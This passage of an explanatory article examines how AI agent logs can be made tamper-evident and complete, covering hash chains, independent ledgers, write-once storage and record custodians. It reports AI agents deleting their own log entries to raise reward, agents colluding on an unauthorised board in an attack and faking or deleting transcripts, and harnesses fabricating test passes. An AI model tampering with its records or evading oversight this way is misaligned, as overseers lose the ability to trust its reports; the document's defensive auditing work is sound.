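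The model name in a log can also be wrong. In June 2026, researchers found a passage in the 319-page safety document for Claude Fable 5 saying that the system would silently hand some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model (Fortune, 2026). A customer who logged only the model requested would have attributed that model's answers to Fable 5. After a backlash, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A log should therefore have separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model the vendor reports having used. The customer would still be relying on the vendor's word, but the vendor could sign each answer together with a hash of the weights, which would at least commit it to one account of which model answered.

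If the vendor has retired the model, the lender's log still shows what the agent recommended, but the lender can no longer experiment with the model. An investigator would like to rerun the woman's application with policy 8 instead of policy 7, to see whether the mistake led to the refusal. The hash would confirm that a surviving copy of the weights was the right one, but nobody can run the test if the vendor has deleted every copy. Even with the right weights, one rerun would prove little, because a model's output is usually partly random. The investigator would have to run the case many times under each policy and compare the refusal rates.

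The FDA guidance covers a similar problem in clinical trials. Under it, a company should obtain the metadata (the data about each record, such as who entered it and when) before it shuts down a system or its contract with a hosting service ends, and should keep the metadata linked to the records. A lender usually can't obtain a commercial model's weights, but it could negotiate for the vendor to preserve them for as long as applicants can complain, or at least to give enough notice for the lender to rerun disputed cases before the model is withdrawn.

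### When unchanged data look tampered with

The same facts written in a different order produce a different hash, as with these two lines in the common data format JSON:

`{"income":42000,"policy":7}`

`{"policy":7,"income":42000}`

Recording a time as local time in one copy and UTC in another has the same effect, so an auditor who exports the log with different software could find that every entry fails the hash check. A fixed encoding, like Agent Flight Recorder's, prevents this. Buta's method for JSON is to sort the field names, remove the spaces and state the time zone. The lender could also store the exact bytes it first hashed and always check those.

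A fixed encoding doesn't help when the lender changes what it records. Suppose the lender adds a field for files obtained from data brokers. If the checking software includes that field when it rehashes old entries, it will add a blank to each one and get the wrong hash. This happened to an unnamed production system, according to the PyPI page for *waxseal*, a small open-source logger for AI agents. The system's operators had added hashed fields without marking the change, and every historical entry failed verification.

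The solution is to store a format version with each entry, so that the checker applies the rules under which the software wrote it. Waxseal uses a hash of the format's description as the version, so changing the fields automatically changes the version. If the checker doesn't recognize a format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" instead of tampered with. The page's contrasting example is an agent-memory tool that accidentally shipped a format change in August 2026. When its developers went back to the older program, it would not open the database unless they switched off the safety check.

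The label "unverifiable" is accurate, but it can also hide tampering. In waxseal's published order of checks, the software looks up an entry's format before it recomputes the hash. Someone could probably alter an entry, give it a made-up format version and leave the stored hashes in place, and the checker would report an unknown format instead of a forgery. An auditor should therefore ask for the description of any unknown format and treat the entry as suspect until the description arrives. If the lender deposits its format descriptions with an outside party when it adopts them, it can't later claim that one is missing.

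Old entries also cause trouble when a company adopts hash chains late, because whoever computes hashes for the existing records could change them first. Buta advises leaving those records unhashed and documenting the date on which the chain begins. Converting records to a new format is also risky. The FDA lets companies discard an original once they have a certified copy with the same information, but the copy can have different bytes, in which case the old hashes no longer match. A company with a hash chain should keep the original bytes as well.

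### Corrections to published safety documents

AI companies also revise the safety documents they publish, and some do it well. The changelog in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card gives dates, old values and usually reasons. In March 2026, better detection of cheating led Anthropic to lower two scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73% after Anthropic marked three solutions as wrong. The score for a team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57% after Anthropic reran 11 problems and eight answers were still correct. Each score lost three correct answers and fell by 0.24 points, and readers can check that the two changes are consistent only because the changelog keeps the old scores.

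An earlier changelog entry covers Anthropic's promise to prepare sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic narrowed this to "all future frontier models", saying the change was to match the wording of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The changelog quotes both versions, so anyone can compare them with the older card. Anthropic also has an earlier copy of the Opus 4.6 card at a separate web address, with a changelog that stops at 10 February.

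The first of those promised reports, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, argues that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own actions. Its title page and contents list have no version number. METR, an external reviewer of the report, distinguished the versions itself. It received an unredacted text on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and sent METR the new text on 3 March.

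METR published both its February review of Anthropic's original report and its March review of the improved text. The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues that the second review leaves out: two significant ones, six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence. One significant issue concerned Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning (training by reward), although such goals might also come from other stages. In the March review, METR raised its rating of the reasoning behind that claim from "Significant issue(s)" to "Sufficient". Both reviews reach the same overall verdict, that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR (2026) recommends the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. If METR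 had published only the March review, readers would have had the impression that Anthropic's argument was sound from the start.

The appendix doesn't itemise every change of wording. In February, METR wrote that the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour offers no strong reassurance about the newer one. In March, it wrote "plausibly significant enough". Readers need both full texts to notice the change. METR also identifies Anthropic's two texts by date, which is a little ambiguous because Anthropic's changelog lists the report as published on 10 February, while METR describes the text it received a day later as a draft. A hash of each file would have identified each text exactly.

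In early 2025, Anthropic removed from its online transparency hub, with little notice, several voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and research on bias. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the discovery to The Midas Project, a watchdog group. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to the publicity by saying that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A dated note on the page would have been more useful than this assurance to later visitors, who may never hear of either the commitments or what Clark said.

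A dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, was less clear-cut. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning an early promise about ASL-4, one of the policy's higher safety levels. The policy's version-history page didn't highlight the change but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it, as Obsolete clarified in a visible note added after publication. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but where few readers would look.

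Outsiders now keep their own copies of AI companies' safety pages. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, the group's dashboard for tracking changes to the major companies' safety policies. ConductAtlas, a smaller tracker, recorded an edit to OpenAI's safety standards page on 24 May 2026 that removed three sentences and modified three others. Its *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) rates the edit as low in severity. ConductAtlas also has before-and-after text from the web page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, including OpenAI's note that it had added information about safeguards on 24 April. With both the company's note and the outside copy, a reader can learn why a company changed a page and check whether its explanation covers all the changes.

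## Can a log with intact hashes still be false or incomplete?

It can, because a hash chain protects only what the harness wrote. Suppose the lender's agent looked the applicant up in a data broker's file and the harness never recorded the lookup. The four entries in the loan log would still form a valid chain, and they would still match a checkpoint the lender filed with a regulator that same evening.

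This log has integrity because nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it is incomplete because an event is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes that financial auditing standards distinguish completeness (the books contain every event) from "occurrence" (the recorded events really happened). If the log contained an approval by an employee who never looked at the case, it would fail the test of occurrence, even with every hash intact.

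A log with numbered entries can still be incomplete, because an event that the harness never records gets no number. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) describes the same limit in RFC 5848, an internet standard for signed system logs. The standard helps a checker detect messages lost in transit, but it doesn't specify which events must produce a message, so someone has to list those events separately. If no rule requires the lender to log lookups in outside databases, an auditor has little basis for calling the missing lookup a gap.

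A log can also have an entry for every action and still omit the detail that matters. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or a way around the policy. Similarly, if a rule depends on a particular field, such as prior approval, and no relevant entry has that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule.

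### Entries lost in a crash

A log can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes an agent that asks to refund $450. The software that vets its tool calls allows the refund and logs the decision, and the money goes out. Then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After the restart, the shortened chain still verifies, and nothing in it shows that the refund took place.

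Shaw reproduced this kind of loss by setting PostgreSQL, a common database, to confirm new entries before they were safely stored on disk, then crashing it in five test runs. The database lost seven decisions that the requesting program had received, at least one in each run, but every hash chain still passed verification. Shaw could detect the losses because the requesting program kept its own list of the answers it got.

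It is safer to store the entry before answering, and to refuse to answer if storage fails. Shaw tested this in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a frozen process or a full disk. Among 155,946 requests, no decision that reached the requesting program was missing from the log. The log also contained decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so an "allowed" entry doesn't prove that the action ran. Storing first also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could record about 58 decisions a second before delays became long.

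Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every tool call goes through the vetting software. A lender worried about crashes should adopt the method, but the method won't reassure an applicant who suspects the lender of leaving entries out of the log.

### Why an omitted action leaves no trace

Omissions can also be deliberate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents deleted log entries about their own actions when asked to, and also without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

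Zhao and colleagues prove that no analysis of the agent's own log can rule out such an omission. The proof compares two possible histories, which for the lender might look like this:

- In the clean history, the agent decides 500 applications in a month, all under the current lending policy.
- In the bad history, it decides the same 500 and one more under the withdrawn policy, and the harness leaves out the extra decision.

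The log contains the same 500 entries in both histories, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. Whether the auditor decides that the agent always followed the policy or that it broke it, the verdict would be wrong in one of the histories. The only safe answer is that the log doesn't settle the question. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the lender never included the omitted decision in the data it signed.

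Zhao and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a claim that an agent always followed a policy:

- Supported: independent evidence shows that the records cover every relevant action, and each action complied.
- Contradicted: the records establish at least one violation.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated violation disproves it, even if half the other records are lost. To support it, an auditor needs evidence about every action, and evidence of any action the agent's own log leaves out has to come from someone else. A violation that consists of something missing, such as an approval nobody gave, is harder to establish, because the approval may have been given and its record lost. The auditor can rule that out only if the record that should contain the approval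 is complete for the period.

Before anyone opens the log, the auditor and the company have to agree on what the claim means. Zhao and colleagues require the claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this requirement because it specifies none of these things.

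### One claim about an email agent

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case without running an agent. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. They narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a written policy. The policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a person approved in advance, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

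The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. Zhao and colleagues vary what the auditor can see.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
| All three logs match for one email | That email complied |
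| The agent logged a click on "confirm" in its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant | That email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| The server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration | That email is undecidable |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

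The agent's own software recorded the click in the chat window. That record shows only that somebody using an employee's account pressed a button, not that the person approved this attachment for this recipient. The lender's entry 4, "Employee confirms refusal", has the same weakness.

The proof about the two histories is valid, but its assumptions are optimistic. The independent writers in the model are always accurate, and in the email case they are other teams at the same firm. Relying on those teams works against a careless team or a misbehaving agent, but management could pressure all three teams if it wanted to hide a violation. The researchers also assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any. That is reasonable for violations, since few companies fabricate evidence against themselves, but a company might well invent records of good conduct. Zhao and colleagues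 didn't test the method. They propose testing it by planting known violations in complete records and then deleting parts of those records.

### Harnesses that write false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did run real agents in *Hearsay*, which they first posted in September 2026 and expanded with more runs in November. They gave five coding harnesses 14 software-repair tasks. Eight tasks imitated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. A Claude model drove 140 runs, a DeepSeek model drove another 140, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

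For their most direct test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify that record during runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, which reported that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but an outside ledger that separately recorded the same events exposed the falsification each time.

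They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log written by the framework, in one case with a checksum that the framework also computed. Language models did the examination and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, but people re-judged only the one verdict on which the two models disagreed. The sample also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

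The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and omits both the reply and the rejection from the saved record. It also drops calls that contain an argument it doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5, the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 of 412 calls in total. With the DeepSeek model, 13 of 28 records had such gaps.

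The refused calls presumably never ran, so these records may still be accurate about what the agent did to the software, but they would mislead an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledger, 33 would mislead a reader in some way, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The other harnesses did much better, but nothing in a record indicates whether it is one of the 33.

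### What careful readers miss

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false record without outside evidence. They made altered versions of 115 records, each with one item removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a Claude model that saw the original and altered versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Three models and twenty people then read the versions one at a time. Three people judged each version, and the majority decided.

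| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panels | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it missed half of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more only because it flagged more records of both kinds. If one record in a hundred were altered, an auditor who relied on Gemini would investigate about 50 unaltered records for each altered one.

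Even a reader who is looking for missing items can fail to notice them. Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether some of the aider records were faithful. It called seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also five of 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful. The argument of Zhao and colleagues predicts this result, since an omission may leave nothing in the record to notice.

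The invented paragraph was easier to catch, but only when the model was asked whether the record was faithful. It then flagged the paragraph in all 14 cases. When asked only what had happened during the run, it quoted the same paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

When given the records, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the finished code alone. But they overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. They labelled 87% to 96% of their quotations as resting on something else, while a mechanical check put the figure at 41% to 69%. A confident and correct account of what went wrong therefore doesn't show that the reader has verified the record.

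### Where a second writer sits

A second writer is a separate party or component that makes its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues chose its position by asking what a harness can't avoid doing. It has to call the model, and it has to act on its environment, meaning the files and programs it works with. They therefore recorded at both points:

- Between the harness and the model, a relay program logs every request and every reply.
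- At the environment, another recorder logs every program the harness starts, every file it changes and every exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.

Both recorders write to the ledger, which the harness can't edit. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

Software then splits the harness's record and the ledger into small units, such as one passage of model text, one tool call or one tool result, and compares them. If a unit is only in the ledger, the harness left it out. If a unit is only in the harness's record, the harness added it or changed its wording. In the loan example, the ledger would contain the model's request for the data broker's file and the contents that came back. The lender's log would contain neither, so the software would report an omission. It would also report any reason for refusal that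 the lender had added but the model never gave.

The recorder at the environment matters because a harness could send the same false data to the model and to the model's record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The false results entered the model's traffic and so that part of the ledger, but the exit codes still showed that the tests had failed. Checking the codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to change, and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness did not falsify results.

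A second record can expose deletions, but it offers less protection if it comes from the same program as the original. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports a small experiment on financial agents in which researchers deleted tool calls from 48 records and compared each with another record made as the tools finished. The comparison caught every deletion and flagged no intact record, while checking the records against a list of required tools caught only half. But both records came from one process, so the comparison would not detect anything that process failed to capture.

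### How many alterations the ledger exposed

In the main tests, Dai and colleagues gave the software one record at a time with its ledger, as an auditor would have them, but no clean copy for comparison.

| Runs | Items removed | Items changed | Items added | All alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
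| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two harnesses added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. With the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records from the DeepSeek runs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the model never receives the last tool result of a run, so the ledger of its traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted that result for one record format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. This reduced the false alarms to one, but a rule written to fit these records would be expected to do well on them.

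The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. None of the 84 clean records raised a false alarm. The software reported omissions in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. All 199 clean records from the two tests raised alarms when the software compared them with the ledger of a different task, so the rules weren't too lax to find anything. The result for the harnesses added later is a little less secure, because the scoring program chosen in advance couldn't read one harness's database properly and found only three of its eight omissions. The researchers counted all eight after decoding the file.

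The original checks missed about a third of the fabrications attempted by an adversary that knew the rules. A repaired version caught every attempt the adversary made in a second round.

The added delay and storage are not major obstacles. The relay added about a millisecond to each call to the model. The stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though a more compact design would need only 1.08 times as much.

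### What can escape both records

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. A lender that ran both the harness and the ledger could rewrite both, so someone else has to run the second writer or at least hold a copy. The model's provider may already have one. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. The provider's copy would be a useful check on a lender, but it wouldn't help in a case like OpenAI's wiki incident, where the company under suspicion was also the provider.

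The ledger holds little evidence of some events. If a harness changes the last tool result of a run, the model never receives either version, and the environment recorder has the program's exit code but not its output. The ledger may hold no evidence of an employee's approval. Unless the approval screen has its own recorder, the lender's claim would still be the only evidence for entry 4 of the loan log.

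An action can also bypass both recorders. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which describes several ways to attach a recorder to an agent, warns that each one "sees only the calls that reach it". Dai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by confining the GPT-5.5 runs to a closed network whose only exit was their relay, and no outside connection succeeded. A lender's agent may need to reach credit bureaus, email and several internal databases, and each connection would have to be recorded. The study also covers only five coding harnesses and tasks of a few minutes, so it is unknown how well the comparison would work on an agent that runs for days, or that handles loans instead of code.

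When no single recorder captures everything, it may still be possible to estimate how much is missing. Theodoro adapts capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose the lender's tool-call logs contain 90 actions, and the final state of its databases shows traces of 60, of which 54 (90%) are also in the logs. If the logs contain the same share of all actions, the total is about 90 / 0.9 = 100. The two sources together contain 96 different actions, so about four are in neither.

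Theodoro tested a version of this on a working system by stopping and restarting the programs that forwarded its logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 valid runs. If the other 23 runs, which Theodoro excluded for technical faults, count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target. The method needed the system's final state, because an estimate from the logs alone was right in only 10 of the 277 runs.

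The method assumes that actions missing from the logs are as likely to leave a trace in the final state as logged ones. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace there. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so its width gave no sign that the estimate had failed. Someone hiding a violation would remove the entries that no other source could reveal. The working-system test also involved no deliberate deletion, so capture-recapture is better suited to finding careless losses than concealment. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions. If it indicated that four were missing from the lender's records, an investigator would have grounds to ask for the data broker's own access log, which might show whether one of them was the lookup.

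## Who should hold the records, and who may change or delete them?

Suppose the lender deletes entry 2 of the loan log. The applicant can use her checkpoint to prove that an entry is missing, but she needs a surviving copy to find out which lending policy the agent applied. So someone has to keep the record where the lender can't delete it, or where deleting it would take several people and leave traces.

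### Storage that refuses to delete

Write-once storage blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting an item before a set date. It originally meant discs that a machine could physically write only once, but today it is usually a software setting in a cloud service. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* is the manual for one such setting at Amazon's cloud business, which offers two kinds of lock:

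- In governance mode, nobody can delete the file or alter the lock without a special permission. An administrator who has the permission can do both.
- In compliance mode, no user can delete the file before the date, including the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. Nobody can shorten the period or change the mode, though authorised users can lengthen the period.

Governance mode mainly protects against accidents and junior staff, and does so imperfectly. AWS's web console sends the override automatically, so an administrator who has permission to use it will succeed in deleting a locked file. Only compliance mode helps against the lender's own managers.

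A locked file can still seem to disappear. If someone sends an ordinary delete request, AWS reports success and puts a "delete marker" on top of the file, but the locked version stays underneath. Uploading a new file under the same name also leaves the old version in place. An auditor who looks only at the latest version may see a replacement for entry 2, or nothing at all, so auditors should always ask for every version.

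The lender usually chooses the retention date. If it locks entries for 90 days and the applicant complains after a year, the lock has already expired. A date on a single file also overrides the store's default, so the harness could give entry 2 a one-day lock in a store with a six-year default. AWS lets customers set a minimum period that would block this, but the lender's administrators set that minimum too, so the auditor has to check the dates on the individual files.

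AWS also offers a legal hold, which has no end date and is useful when a complaint arrives just before a lock expires. Any user with the right permission can remove the hold, so the manager whose decision is in dispute shouldn't have that permission.

The only way to delete a file early in compliance mode is to delete the entire AWS account. That would be drastic for a company that ran its whole business from one account, but security teams often keep logs in a separate account to protect them from intruders, and the lender could close that one with little disruption. A lender that goes bankrupt may also lose the account without anyone meaning to hide anything. The simplest protection is to keep a locked copy in an account that belongs to someone else.

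### Dividing the rights inside the company

Companies can also make tampering harder by dividing the powers it requires among several people, which accountants call separation of duties. For example, the employee who approves payments shouldn't also keep the books, because that person could steal money and hide the theft.

The first step for an AI system is to give the agent no write access to its own log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) draws this lesson from the outside investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

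Telling an agent to leave the log alone is weak protection. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios drawn from real incidents, many involving people who claimed authority they didn't have. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. The scenarios weren't specifically about logs, but there is little reason to expect agents to be more reliable with them.

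Kodathala instead proposes a gateway on a separate machine where the agent has no credentials. The gateway checks which user sent the latest message, compares each tool call with a written policy, and adds its decision to a hash chain before the agent can act. With the gateway, none of the attacks succeeded against any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds longer.

This works only for calls that go through the gateway. In tests with two agent harnesses, Kodathala left on the harnesses' built-in tools for files, commands and web access. The model used those tools and never went through the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. A company has to disable built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, or block their access to anything important. Kodathala concedes that the gateway's own log also needs a checkpoint stored elsewhere.

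For the loan log, the lender could divide the rights like this:

| Role | Add entries | Read entries | Edit entries | Delete entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engineer | Corrections only, as new entries | Yes, and the system logs each reading | No | No |
| Storage administrator | No | Encrypted form only | No | Only after the retention date and with the compliance officer's approval |
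| Compliance officer | No | Yes, and the system logs each reading | No | Can approve a deletion but not carry it out |
| Signing service | No | Checkpoints only | No | No |

Nobody can edit an entry, and every deletion takes two people. The two should work in different departments, since members of one team may share a reason to hide a mistake. The rule would stop a guilty manager acting alone, but it might not stop a chief executive who orders both people to delete an entry.

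The signing service has its own row because a harness that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log. A separate service can sign checkpoints without releasing the key. The service should also require proof that each new checkpoint extends the last one it signed, because otherwise it will sign checkpoints of a rewritten log too.

The lender can also split the signing key so that every signature requires the cooperation of an auditor or an archive. Brömme suggests such threshold signatures but adds that their value depends on how independent the participants are. The signers also see only a hash, so they wouldn't notice if an attacker who controls the logging software replaced a damaging entry with a harmless one before they signed.

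A record of who reads the log is also useful. It can expose snooping in applicants' files, and it may show that a manager opened entry 2 just before it disappeared. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises that each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, the access is recorded in a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". This constrains the reviewers, but customers still have to trust Anthropic as a whole. Eligible customers can get their own access logs and control the encryption keys.

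The same limit applies to every arrangement inside one company. Brömme notes that a log the operator runs in its own domain may be tamper-evident but "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". The lender's directors can replace the compliance officer, reassign the permissions and close the account.

### Seven possible custodians

The lender could instead give copies to outsiders, though each has weaknesses. In this table, the operator is the company that runs the agent.

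| Custodian | Who could delete the record? | Who could pressure the custodian? | What would a breach expose? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its administrators and managers | Its own executives | The full log | The operator |
| Operator's customer | The customer | The operator, through contract terms | That customer's records | The customer, or the operator as part of the service |
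| Model provider | The provider, often automatically within weeks | Large customers and governments | Requests and replies from many companies | The provider, which can pass on the cost |
| Paid archive | The archive's staff, and the operator if its contract allows | The operator, which pays the bills | Full logs from many clients | The operator |
| Auditor or insurer | Its staff, under its own retention rules | The operator, which pays the fees or premiums | Whatever it has collected from its clients | The operator |
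| Regulator | Its officials | Politicians and industry lobbyists | Potentially the records of a whole industry | Taxpayers, or companies through levies |
| Public log of hashes | Nobody, once outsiders have copies | The log's operator, though a rewrite would conflict with those copies | Very little, though someone might guess a short entry and test the guess | The operator, usually a small fee |

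Customers are attractive custodians because their interests often conflict with the operator's. A bank that buys an AI agent from a software vendor has a reason to store the agent's logs and the staff to do it. A loan applicant has just as good a reason to keep records, but she may lose a letter or a file long before she needs it. The bank's copy protects the bank against the vendor, but it doesn't help an applicant who suspects the bank.

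Insurers can have a conflict of interest as record holders. Before a claim, an insurer wants accurate records so that it can price the risk. But once the applicant sues, the lender's liability insurer may have to pay her damages, so it too would benefit if entry 2 went missing. Auditors and archives are unlikely to destroy records outright, because they could lose their reputations and other clients. But they may accept a contract that lets the lender shorten the retention period, and the applicant would never see that contract.

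A regulator is harder for the lender to influence and can usually demand records by law. However, a central store of everyone's loan applications would be expensive and a tempting target for hackers. If the regulator holds only checkpoints, it avoids both problems but can't restore anything the lender deletes. A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to hold checkpoints for all decisions and full copies for those that are riskiest or have drawn a complaint.

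### Logs that customers can check

Several developers are trying to give customers stronger evidence than the vendor's assurances. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an AI agent and writes its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash chain. A customer can check the chain without a key, an account or the vendor's permission.

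The *halo-record* package alone cannot catch a vendor that rebuilds the hash chain. That takes a witness, an outside party that regularly receives the number of entries and the latest hash. The package's PyPI page says this further down, but it first advertises the package as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is too strong without a witness.

A witness can only show that entries it once counted are still there, and it never receives their contents. It therefore cannot prove that the record is complete, although the page presents it as the way to do so.

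Even the package's own log leaves out the raw inputs. It holds their hashes and a summary that software has tried to strip of passwords and personal data. This makes the log safer to share with a customer, but someone still has to keep the originals if anyone may need to read them later.

Kuan expects vendors to adopt the package "because it closes deals". Corporate customers already send vendors long security questionnaires, and a log they can test is more convincing than written assurances. Kuan told Zorz that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers have begun to ask about it. Kuan has a commercial interest, since he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. He says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

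AI audit records have no common format yet. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes logs that witnesses countersign, so that a business can check an agent's history without trusting the company that runs the agent. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several parallel proposals for signed and chained records, and acknowledges that neither technique is new. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which are not standards.

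People harmed by an agent may not be its operator's customers. Customer-held copies of the logs would not have helped Hugging Face, because it had no contract that gave it the attacking agents' logs. The attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and according to Kuan, the company reported that it could retrieve only some of the logs.

### What model providers keep, and for how long

The model's provider could be a convenient second custodian, since every request passes through its servers. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the copies the provider returned matched an independent ledger exactly. But providers keep these copies mainly to detect abuse, and don't keep them for long.

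| Provider | Ordinary retention of API requests and replies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Some features store data until someone deletes them; approved customers can have their content left out of the logs |
| Anthropic | No conversation content by default | 30 days for its most capable models; up to two years for flagged conversations |
| Google | 55 days for the Gemini API | |

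An API is the connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model. Anthropic's row comes from *API and data retention*, which doesn't quite match another Anthropic page, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The second page gives deletion within 30 days as the standard for API customers. The difference hardly matters to the loan applicant, because if she complains after a year, the ordinary copy will be gone under either policy, and under OpenAI's and Google's too.

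Some newer products keep much more. Anthropic stores transcripts of certain sessions on employees' own machines for six years unless the customer's organisation sets a different period. Transcripts from its Managed Agents service, which runs agents on a customer's behalf, last until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also keeps some conversation and agent data until someone deletes them. These records are useful to a company that wants to study its own agents, but they are a weak protection for the applicant because the lender can delete them.

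Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's replies after it returns the answer, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to get approval for this arrangement. Law firms, hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it, since hackers can't steal data from the provider that it hasn't stored. But it can leave the lender with the only record of what its agent and the model sent each other. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, but these wouldn't show which lending policy the agent applied.

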